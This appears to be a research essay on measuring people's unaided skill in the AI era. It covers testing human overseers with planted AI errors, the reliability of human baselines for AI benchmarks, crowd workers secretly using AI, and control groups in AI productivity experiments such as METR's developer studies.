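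For AI oversight, the simulator check transfers best to jobs where a person may suddenly have to take over. It can measure skill with the AI off and can also simulate AI failures. But someone has to build a realistic simulation. A hospital could use old scans with known outcomes and a law firm could use a closed case, while an organisation whose AI runs a new kind of process may have no past cases to use.

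### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Breast screening already has a collection of old cases for this purpose. PERFORMS is a British scheme in which people who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening, judge sets of difficult cases whose correct answers the organisers know. Each set typically has 60 cases, and readers normally take two sets a year. The scheme is more than 30 years old. Loughborough University, whose research underlies it, says it is compulsory for every UK practitioner. The organisers compare each reader with the rest and can identify those who score significantly lower.

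A test set solves the problem of rare faults. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader has to examine 5,000 women's images to see 40 cancers, and may wait years to learn which ones he or she missed. A test set can contain dozens of cancers, and everyone judges the same images, so a low score can't be due to an unlucky mix of patients.

In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) gave the PERFORMS test to readers in an international screening trial and concluded that scores can reflect how well people read in practice. About 2.7% of the readers were extremely poor at detecting cancer, and 1.8% at recognising which women could safely go home. Problems this rare would be easy to miss in a clinic's overall results, especially where two people read each image.

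Researchers have also run AI systems on the same test sets, and one commercial system did about as well as the average reader.

PERFORMS is the closest existing model for measuring skill with the AI off. To measure error detection too, it would need an addition such as a second set of cases that includes the AI's opinions, some of them known to be wrong. If the two sets were equally hard, the difference between a reader's scores on them would indicate how much the AI's mistakes mislead that reader.

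A test set still can't show how carefully someone reads in everyday work, because readers know that they are being tested and that the set contains many cancers. The organisers of PERFORMS also discourage trainees from taking it, because the cases are meant to challenge people who read regularly. A profession that wanted to check whether newcomers had ever acquired the skill would need a separate, easier test.

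### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports test their security staff during normal work. When passengers' bags go through the X-ray machine, the system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image. In the EU, screeners whose detection rate falls below a set threshold must have extra training.

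Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They divided each screener's events into two halves and checked how closely the two detection rates agreed. In the earlier years, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of roughly 0.7, which is enough for a first indication but not for decisions about someone's job. If the number of events increases by a factor of k, reliability rises from r to

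kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many events, or almost 400 per screener. Later in the study even 0.7 required 189 events, because the average detection rate had risen to about 90% and the screeners' scores had become too similar to tell apart with fewer. Some of that rise may have come from screeners getting to know the images.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners whose detection rate for fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, so the fictional threats distinguished better screeners from worse ones. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who detects 90% of fictional threats would detect 90% of real ones.

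Planting known errors in the AI work that people review is the most promising of the three methods for measuring whether overseers notice AI errors. People don't know which case is the test, and the planted errors make faults less rare, which helps because people tend to overlook things they hardly ever see. A bank could add fictional loan applications with wrong AI recommendations to an officer's queue. A software company could put a known bug into AI-written code and remove it before release if the reviewer missed it.

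How practical this is depends on how many cases a person handles. An officer who handles 100 applications a day sees about 12,500 in half a year, so 100 inserted errors would add less than 1% to the workload. For a specialist who handles ten a day, the same 100 errors would add 8%.

The test must also include enough cases where the AI is right. The airport's system recorded only whether screeners caught the fictional threats, so someone who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. Similarly, a reviewer who overruled every AI recommendation would get a perfect score on a test that included only cases where the AI is wrong.

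Another difficulty is that reviewers may recognise invented AI errors as fake, much as screeners in research cited by Buser and colleagues thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Testers can use errors that the AI has actually made, but a new model may fail in ways nobody has yet seen. A good score on inserted errors is therefore evidence that a reviewer is paying attention and knows the familiar kinds of mistake, but weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones.

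### When AI is better than every person

Requiring overseers to have unaided skill makes sense when they are about as good as the AI, but when the AI is much better, an overseer's excellent results without it are a poor reason to let her overrule it freely. Suppose an AI system catches 99.5% of faults and the best human expert, working alone, catches 80%. The AI's few misses will probably be difficult cases, so perhaps the expert catches a tenth of them, which raises the total by 0.05 percentage points. She would cancel that gain by wrongly dismissing one in 2,000 of the AI's correct alarms.

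Whether overseers need to be able to do the work themselves depends on the kind of error they have to catch. Being able to check the work may be enough for false alarms and false statements. If an AI system draws a box around a harmless fold of the bowel, the doctor only has to look at that spot, and if it cites a case that doesn't exist, a lawyer can find that out by looking the case up. Catching omissions takes much of the same skill as doing the work alone, unless another tool can do the searching. Without such a tool, a doctor can discover that the system failed to mark a growth only by searching the bowel, which is the original task, and a lawyer has to do the research again to find out that it missed the decisive case.

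An organisation also needs people who can take over if the AI stops working. How many depends on whether the work can wait. Pilots have to land the plane even if the autopilot would have done it better, so every crew needs people who can fly by hand. A screening mammogram can usually wait a day or two, so a hospital group might need only a few readers who keep in practice, or a second AI system from another supplier.

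Tucker describes two reactions to AI that finds more disease while doctors put in less effort. One is that nobody should mind as long as patients do better. This is right about the average patient. The other is that an unsupervised, biased system could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale. That is a reason to keep some independent check, but it need not be a person approving each case. If overseers miss most of the known errors in a test, their approval is not a safeguard, and the organisation would do better to spend the money on monitoring outcomes or limiting what the AI may do.

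That test gets harder to write as AI improves, because experts who can't recognise a wrong answer can't supply the correct one either. Breast screening can partly avoid this problem because cancers that everyone missed often show up within a few years, and the old images can then go into a test set. When it takes decades to learn whether a decision was right, there may be no such cases to use.

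## How trustworthy are the human scores that AI systems are compared with?

Researchers also test people without AI to get human baselines for judging AI systems. An error in a baseline can change the conclusion about a model even if the model's score is correct.

### What a human baseline depends on

Suppose ten people take a 100-question test. Nine get 60 right and the tenth gets 95. A model that gets 80 right beats the average of 63.5 but loses to the best person, so whether AI appears to have overtaken people depends on which score it is compared with. The human scores also depend on who took the test, how long they had, and whether they could use a calculator or a search engine. Pay matters too, because people who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to think hard about the later questions.

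*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, gives no human baseline. Its reason is that the human pass rate would depend on people's experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and there is no standard choice for any of these. This is a good argument against talking about a single "human level". But researchers can still report how one group did under stated conditions, such as accountants with five years' experience working alone for four hours, and let readers decide whether that is the group they care about.

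Few reports of human scores state the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Their checklist, drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation, covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. They concluded that, although people often call models "super-human", existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

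### How a few AI users can change the result

Suppose people average h without AI, and participants who secretly use AI average a. If a share c of the participants do so, the measured baseline is

(1 − c)h + ca.

If the participants who use AI all hand in unchanged answers from the model under test, the human baseline moves towards the model's score but can't pass it. This is why GPT-4o's lead in the first section's example shrank but did not disappear. The baseline can overtake the model only if participants use a different model or improve on the answers they get.

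| Test | People without AI | AI that participants use | AI under test | Correct result | Share of AI users that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap model on hard science questions | 66% | 90% | 70% | AI ahead by 4 points | More than 17% |
| A new model on puzzles that older models do badly | 95% | 60% | 90% | People ahead by 5 points | More than 14% |

Participants' use of AI hides that the cheap model is better than people at the science questions. It also lowers the human score on the puzzles, which makes the new model look superhuman when it isn't.

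Baselines from small groups are especially vulnerable to participants using AI. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of how well AI understands social situations in videos, five people each answered 300 questions and averaged 85.3%. Their scores all fell between 84.3% and 86.7%, so none stood out. In a group of five, one person using AI is a 20% share, which would be enough to reverse either result in the table. If the baseline is the best person's score, a single AI user can set it however large the group is.

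### How many paid online participants use AI?

Researchers often recruit participants through websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pay people to complete short tasks. Estimates of how many of these people use AI range from almost none to nearly all.

Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They recorded what people copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who copied a long passage from the survey and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

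Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some of the people who admitted using it may have been clicking at random. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few people may have been running many accounts. In any of these cases, a baseline from the Mechanical Turk group would have been useless.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied only Prolific. They first surveyed 2,500 of its workers. Of the roughly 500 they asked directly, 11% said they had at some point used AI to help with a study. The others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some lists included a statement about using AI, so the difference in average counts gave an estimate of AI use without revealing any one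 worker's answer. That estimate was 14%, not significantly different from 11%.

The researchers also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. For each conversation that took place during a submission, a language model judged whether ChatGPT had helped with that submission. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT in only about one submission in 18.

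The two results for Prolific conflict less than they seem. Xu and Malkin's estimate of 8% comes from only 50 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%. They also ran a longer version of the survey and one that asked people not to use AI. Across all three versions, they flagged only 5 of 150 Prolific participants, or 3%. Their survey contained open questions, which take effort to answer and are easy to give to a chatbot, whereas Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. Sehgal and colleagues could also see only ChatGPT use, although about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. However, they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI more than the average worker.

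The very large difference between the two sites is probably real, although a sample of 49 people is too small to give a precise figure for Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier study, which estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise texts.

The 1% average may be too low for AI baselines. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in studies that paid more and took longer, and participants used AI for knowledge or reasoning in about half of the assisted submissions. A baseline for a hard benchmark usually needs long, well-paid sessions.

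Ordinary checks don't seem to catch much of this. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI. Prolific's detector covers only open questions, but about half of the assisted submissions included help with multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed formats.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Those 44 are researchers who had ever seen a case, so AI may have been used in only a few per cent of answers. Twenty-five of them had excluded the affected answers, but six had kept them without any special treatment.

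Nearly two-thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that checking for fast completion will miss many AI users. Banning copy and paste also worked badly. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

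### Puzzles in a supervised room

The ARC Prize Foundation avoids most of these problems by testing people in person. Its ARC-AGI puzzles measure how well people and AI systems work out unfamiliar rules. More than 400 untrained people tried the second set, mostly in San Diego (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The third set consists of small computer games with no instructions, so players must discover the goal as well as the rules.

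According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. If everyone came once, the fixed payments alone totalled between $56,000 and $68,000. Participants had no outside tools, so secret AI use is unlikely.

The bonus led some people to rush through the games and give up on hard ones to find easier ones, so the foundation excluded their sessions. This was reasonable, but it means that the baseline describes only the participants who made an effort.

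The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. It tested each game on ten people and accepted the game only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person may therefore fail some of the games, though many were solved by six or more people.

The score also depends on which person the AI system is compared with. If a person needs h moves to finish a level and an AI system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on how much it can gain by beating the person. The foundation takes h from the median person among those who finished. If that person took 10 moves and the AI system took 30, the system scores 11%. If the foundation had chosen a slower finisher who took 15 moves, the same AI performance would score 25%. The choice of person hardly mattered in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, but it could decide whether a later model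 counts as matching people.

### A test of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested AI systems on questions meant to be easy for people. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, using only pen and paper or a plain on-screen scratchpad. They could not use AI, web searches or calculators. This is stricter than "unaided" as used here, but the models had no tools either.

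People got 80.3% of these answers right. The researchers then kept only questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, and removed others that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The human score on the remaining 136 questions was 90.8%.

Part of that rise is a selection effect. Suppose every question were equally hard, and people had an 80% chance of getting each one right. Some questions would get three or four correct answers by luck, and the average human score on those would be 87.5%. A new group of people would score 80% on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues used the human answers mainly to check that the questions were easy, and the procedure is good enough for that. But 90.8% is probably too high as a human baseline, and a fair baseline would require testing new people.

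The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required them to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the questions. The people answered only one version, once, so the 86% isn't evidence that the models are less reliable than people. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real mistakes are probably concentrated on certain questions, so the true figure would be higher, but this study doesn't show whether it would reach 86%.

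The comparison also depends on the mix of questions. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on images, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. A test with more image questions would therefore favour people.

### How long experts take

Some evaluations measure AI against how long experts take to complete tasks instead of against their scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon". A horizon of two hours means the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

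Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They had human times for 148 of the 169 tasks and estimated the rest. They paid bonuses, collected recordings of the work, and screened out attempts that used prohibited AI tools.

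*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports, however, that people were allowed to use language models on RE-Bench, a group of seven research tasks in METR's set. Those tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours, so AI help would not have shortened the human times. It would have raised the score a model needed to count as successful, making the model look less capable.

Human scores depend heavily on which people are measured. On a few of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Both sets of times are valid, but one measures people new to the project and the other measures people who know it well. The human times behind METR's time horizons are closer to those of newcomers, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that they are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in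 their usual jobs.

METR also averages only the successful attempts at the longer tasks, 286 of 558. This pushes the times in the opposite direction, because it leaves out people who would have finished with more time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and estimates that different conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

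These errors affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, according to the revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. If all the human times were too long by a factor of k, models would reach any given horizon later than METR's chart shows, by

131 × log₂(k) days.

The delay is about four months if the times are twice as long as they should be. Even if METR had used maintainers who were 5 to 18 times as fast, the delay would be only about 10 to 18 months.

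The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a more extreme example, using a different definition of the horizon. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. But the same assumption only moves its forecast of when AI reaches human level from early to late 2026.

This reassurance depends on the error being about the same for all tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. These long tasks matter most for the newest models. By May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If people had AI help on the newer tasks but not the older ones, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and AI progress would look slower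 than it is.

### Can researchers reuse an old baseline?

New baselines are expensive and may be contaminated, so researchers have good reason to reuse old ones. Answers from before late 2022 can't have come from ChatGPT. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) relied on this in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, where they assumed that people had written all the answers in four surveys from 2021. Language models asked to spot AI text wrongly flagged between 6% and 42% of those answers on average, depending on the model.

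Old questions may no longer give a fair score for AI. ARC-AGI puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code in its reasoning without being told it. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. The human scores on those puzzles are still valid, but the AI's score may now partly reflect practice on very similar problems. Researchers can write new questions, but then they need a new human baseline.

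The questions also have to stay the same. In its January update, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks, revising the human times for 13 and keeping the old times for the other 27. Keeping the old times is fine if the changes only made the wording clearer, but a change that makes a task harder or easier requires new human attempts.

People's skills may change as well. A model that beats a programming baseline from 2021 is better than the programmers tested then, but today's programmers may be better or worse than that group when they work without AI. This matters less for short visual puzzles, because few people practise them and there is little reason to think people have become much worse at them in five years.

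Future researchers can judge whether a baseline is reusable only if its makers recorded enough about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. That would show whether AI was allowed, but not whether people obeyed the rules. A reusable baseline also needs:

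- the exact questions, instructions and scoring rules, with each person's answer to each question;
- the date, the place or website, the pay, the time limit and the time each person took;
- how the researchers checked for AI use, and whom they excluded and why.

Individual answers are especially useful because they let researchers remove a question and recalculate the human score if the question turns out to be faulty or an AI company has trained on it. Researchers can't do this with only an average.

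Most existing baselines would probably fail these requirements, since only one of the 49 in the *HumanVQA* audit gave a time limit. If the questions and instructions survive, researchers can repeat part of the test with a new group in a supervised room. Fixed payments for 50 people would come to about $6,000 to $7,000 at the ARC Prize Foundation's rates. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the new average would be accurate to within about 3 points.

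If the new average is close to the old one, the rest of the old baseline is probably safe to reuse. If it is lower, people's skills may have declined, the new group may be weaker, or the old participants may have had help. That help can't have come from AI if the baseline predates ChatGPT. But AI help is a serious possibility if researchers collected the baseline online after 2022 without checking for it, and they should then replace the old scores with supervised ones.

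## Can experiments still find people who work without AI?

To learn how much AI changes what people get done, researchers need a control group that works without it. They can still recruit one for short tasks in a supervised room, but recruiting one for ordinary professional work has become much harder. Some people refuse to give up AI even for pay, and others join the control group and secretly use it.

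### Why researchers need a control group

If a programmer finishes a task in three hours with AI, nobody can observe how long it would have taken her without AI. Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't is a poor substitute, because the users may be more skilled or have easier work. If access to AI is instead assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their results is an estimate of AI's effect.

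The accuracy of the estimate depends on the control group. If people in that group secretly use AI, AI looks less useful than it is, as explained in the first section. The same happens if the people who would gain most from AI refuse to take part.

### METR's developer studies

METR, which also produced the time horizons in the previous section, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points on average.

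METR began a second study in August 2025, when more developers were using coding agents, AI systems that can write and test code with little supervision. The 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first study, submitted more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

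| What happened | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI | Too small, if the people who expect most from AI also gain most |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because more AI enthusiasts probably stayed away |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too small, because AI would probably have helped most with these tasks |
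| Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
| Some developers did other work while their agents ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out time spent directing the agents |

If developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up, an experiment can miss a large effect. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 10 hours with or without AI, and the other half take 10 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI then cuts her total working time by 40%. If she submits only half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured cut is 27%. If she submits none of them, it is zero. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

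An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated that AI sped up work by 6% across all the tasks, but by 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, so withholding those tasks would have lowered the average. But if the withheld tasks had also shown a 12% speed-up, the overall figure would still have been below 12%. The true effect is much larger only if AI would have helped far more with the withheld tasks, or with the work of the people who refused to join.

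Lost practice could have the opposite effect. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people who use agents every day have become slower without them, the experiment still measures what they would lose by giving up AI tomorrow, but it overstates what they gained by adopting it.

METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The direction of most of the biases makes this likely, but the second study gives little idea of how much larger the speedup was.

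### Estimates without an unaided group

METR has since tried several ways of estimating AI's effect without asking anyone to stop using AI. Each needs another source for the comparison with work done without AI.

One option is to have AI estimate how long work would take without it. In a February research note, METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The results implied that staff did these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the agent. METR treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because people do things with AI that they would not otherwise have bothered to do. When compared with 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI, a research group, also used language models' time estimates in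 a study of software engineers, and acknowledges that it had no comparison with engineers working without AI.

Researchers can also ask workers how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first study. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

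Researchers can also work backwards from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output there. This assumes that a line of code represents as much work as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR drew on performance data, computing power, staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. That 80% is a judgement about what would have happened without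 AI, since there is no otherwise identical company working without it to compare Anthropic with.

METR's newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), keeps random assignment but drops the unaided group. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have much less reason to refuse to take part. However, the result measures only how much more the newer model helps, not what either model adds to unaided work.

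In principle, researchers could link such comparisons. If people with an old model are 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, and people with a new model are 1.8 times as fast as people with the old one, then people with the new model are 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. This works only if both ratios hold for the same kinds of people and tasks, and any error in one ratio carries over to the result. Researchers also have to measure the first ratio while enough people are still willing to work without AI.

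### Correcting for secret AI use

The developers in METR's study openly said they were reluctant to work without AI. Participants in other experiments may use it anyway, as some crowd workers do. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) looked for this in an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and a randomly chosen treatment group had a built-in AI assistant.

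The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, recorded who left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the control group, 31% left the page. The researchers found direct evidence of AI, such as stray pieces of a chatbot conversation, in these people's answers for 6% of the control group. For another 7%, the answers suddenly got longer, like those of people who used the assistant. So an estimated 13% of the control group used AI, compared with 84% of the treatment group.

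These two figures allow a correction. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so about 13% of all participants would have used AI in either group, and 16% would not have used it even with the assistant available. The other 71% would have used it only if the experiment provided it.

| How people respond to the assignment | Share | Average gain from being in the treatment group | Contribution to the difference between groups |
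|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in either group | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Use AI in neither group | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Use AI only in the treatment group | 71% | E | 0.71 × E |

The whole difference between the groups therefore comes from people whose use of AI changed. If D is the observed difference in scores, and u₁ and u₀ are the shares who used AI in the treatment and control groups, then

E = D / (u₁ − u₀).

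If the treatment group scored 7.1 points higher, for example, the effect on people whose use changed would be 7.1 / 0.71 = 10 points. Cruces and colleagues reported uncorrected effects because they wanted to know the effect of access to AI. The correction would raise their estimates from 1.24 to about 1.8 standard deviations for less educated participants and from 0.83 to about 1.2 for more educated ones.

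The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The assignment affects scores only by changing whether people use AI. This fails if those who would use AI in either group get a better system in one of them.
- Nobody uses AI only when the experiment forbids it.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect another's score. This is plausible for strangers online but less so for classmates or colleagues.
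- The estimates of AI use are right. Someone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in slowly would have escaped detection. If 25% of the control group had really used AI, the 7.1 points would imply an effect of 12 points instead of 10. If only the 6% with direct evidence had, it would imply 9.1.

Even if all of these hold, the corrected figure applies only to people whose use of AI changed. It may be wrong for those who would use AI whatever the rules, and it can't correct for the bias caused by people refusing to join.

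Secret use also increases the number of participants an experiment needs. To detect the same effect of AI as reliably as if everyone followed the rules, researchers need 1/(u₁ − u₀)² times as many people, where u₁ − u₀ is the difference in AI use between the two groups. If that difference is 71 percentage points, they need about twice as many.

When the two groups' AI use differs very little, the correction can give absurd results. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) compared 400 social scientists who were given free access to a coding agent with a control group that could still use AI. In the group with free access, 34% used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group. The group with free access also started 14% more empirical projects. Dividing 14% by the 9-point difference in use would imply an increase of about 155% among people who took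 up AI because of the offer, which is hard to believe. Free access probably also led some people who would have used AI anyway to use it more, or to use a better tool. The trial is still a fair test of what handing out a coding agent does, but it reveals little about how these social scientists would work without AI.

### Is "internet only" still a fair control?

Many experiments let the control group use the internet, which was once a good stand-in for working without AI. Search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results, so people with ordinary internet access may get AI help without looking for it. An experiment that labels such a control group "internet only" is comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have a more limited form of AI.

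Researchers can remove AI help with enough effort. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices who worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 76 people in the control group worked in a separate space from the AI group, on laptops and phones the researchers provided. The researchers blocked AI search summaries and all known AI tools, along with email and messaging. In an exit survey, four people in the control group still reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, and the researchers could not block AI use at home.

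The control group worked without AI, but the result was still unclear because so few people succeeded. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the main sequence of tasks, which gave the experiment only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Researchers following the STREAM reporting standard from the previous section could list "internet access" among people's resources without saying whether the search engine gave AI answers. STREAM explicitly excludes randomised trials, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for them. The paper recommends stating each result together with the comparison condition and the study period. For an internet group, the description of the condition should include the search engine, whether its AI answers were on, and which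 sites and tools the researchers blocked.

Whether an experiment should block its control group from using AI depends on the question. If a government wants to know what a new model adds to the risk of misuse, the control group should probably have the AI tools that everyone already has. To learn what AI adds to unaided ability, the control group needs an internet without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running such experiments, who described the shifting baseline as a recurring problem. They proposed, among other solutions, shared conventions for control groups. Without these, a smaller effect in a later experiment might mean only that its control group had better AI.

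### Which remedies would help?

METR suggests that higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. For someone earning $150,000 a year, that is about $3,600. The enthusiasts whose absence causes most of the bias would presumably want more. METR calls this evidence weak, partly because the question was hypothetical, and suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Higher pay gives people more reason to join and then use AI secretly, so it works best with supervision.

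Short supervised sessions would prevent most secret use, and more people might agree to give up AI for a day than for months. Longer supervised experiments are expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory study at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four new leading models during the study. A day of programming in a computer room would be far cheaper, but it can't show how AI affects a six-month project.

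Giving everyone the same tasks stops people from withholding the ones they would hate to do without AI. If researchers also score partial work, a task that someone abandons still counts. But the developers would no longer work on code they know well, which was a strength of METR's original design. AI may help more with unfamiliar code, so the result might not apply to their normal work. Researchers could keep some realism by drawing tasks at random from a project's existing list of bugs and requests, instead of letting developers choose.

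METR also considers assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole study. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more would probably refuse to join, because they would risk doing all their work without AI instead of half. The results would also be less precise, because developers differ so much in speed. If the standard deviation of their average task times were half the mean, 57 developers split into two groups would give a 95% interval of about ±26 percentage points, even if each person did enough tasks for luck to average out. METR's interval for its 47 new developers was only about ±12 points, because each of them worked both with and without AI.

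Randomising people, or even whole teams, makes more sense than randomising tasks when the benefits of AI spread from one task or person to another. The trial guidelines recommend choosing the unit of randomisation with this in mind. If a programmer in the control group reuses code that a colleague's AI wrote, that programmer is not really working without AI. The benefits can also spread between one person's tasks, since what a developer learns from AI on Monday may help with an unaided task on Tuesday.

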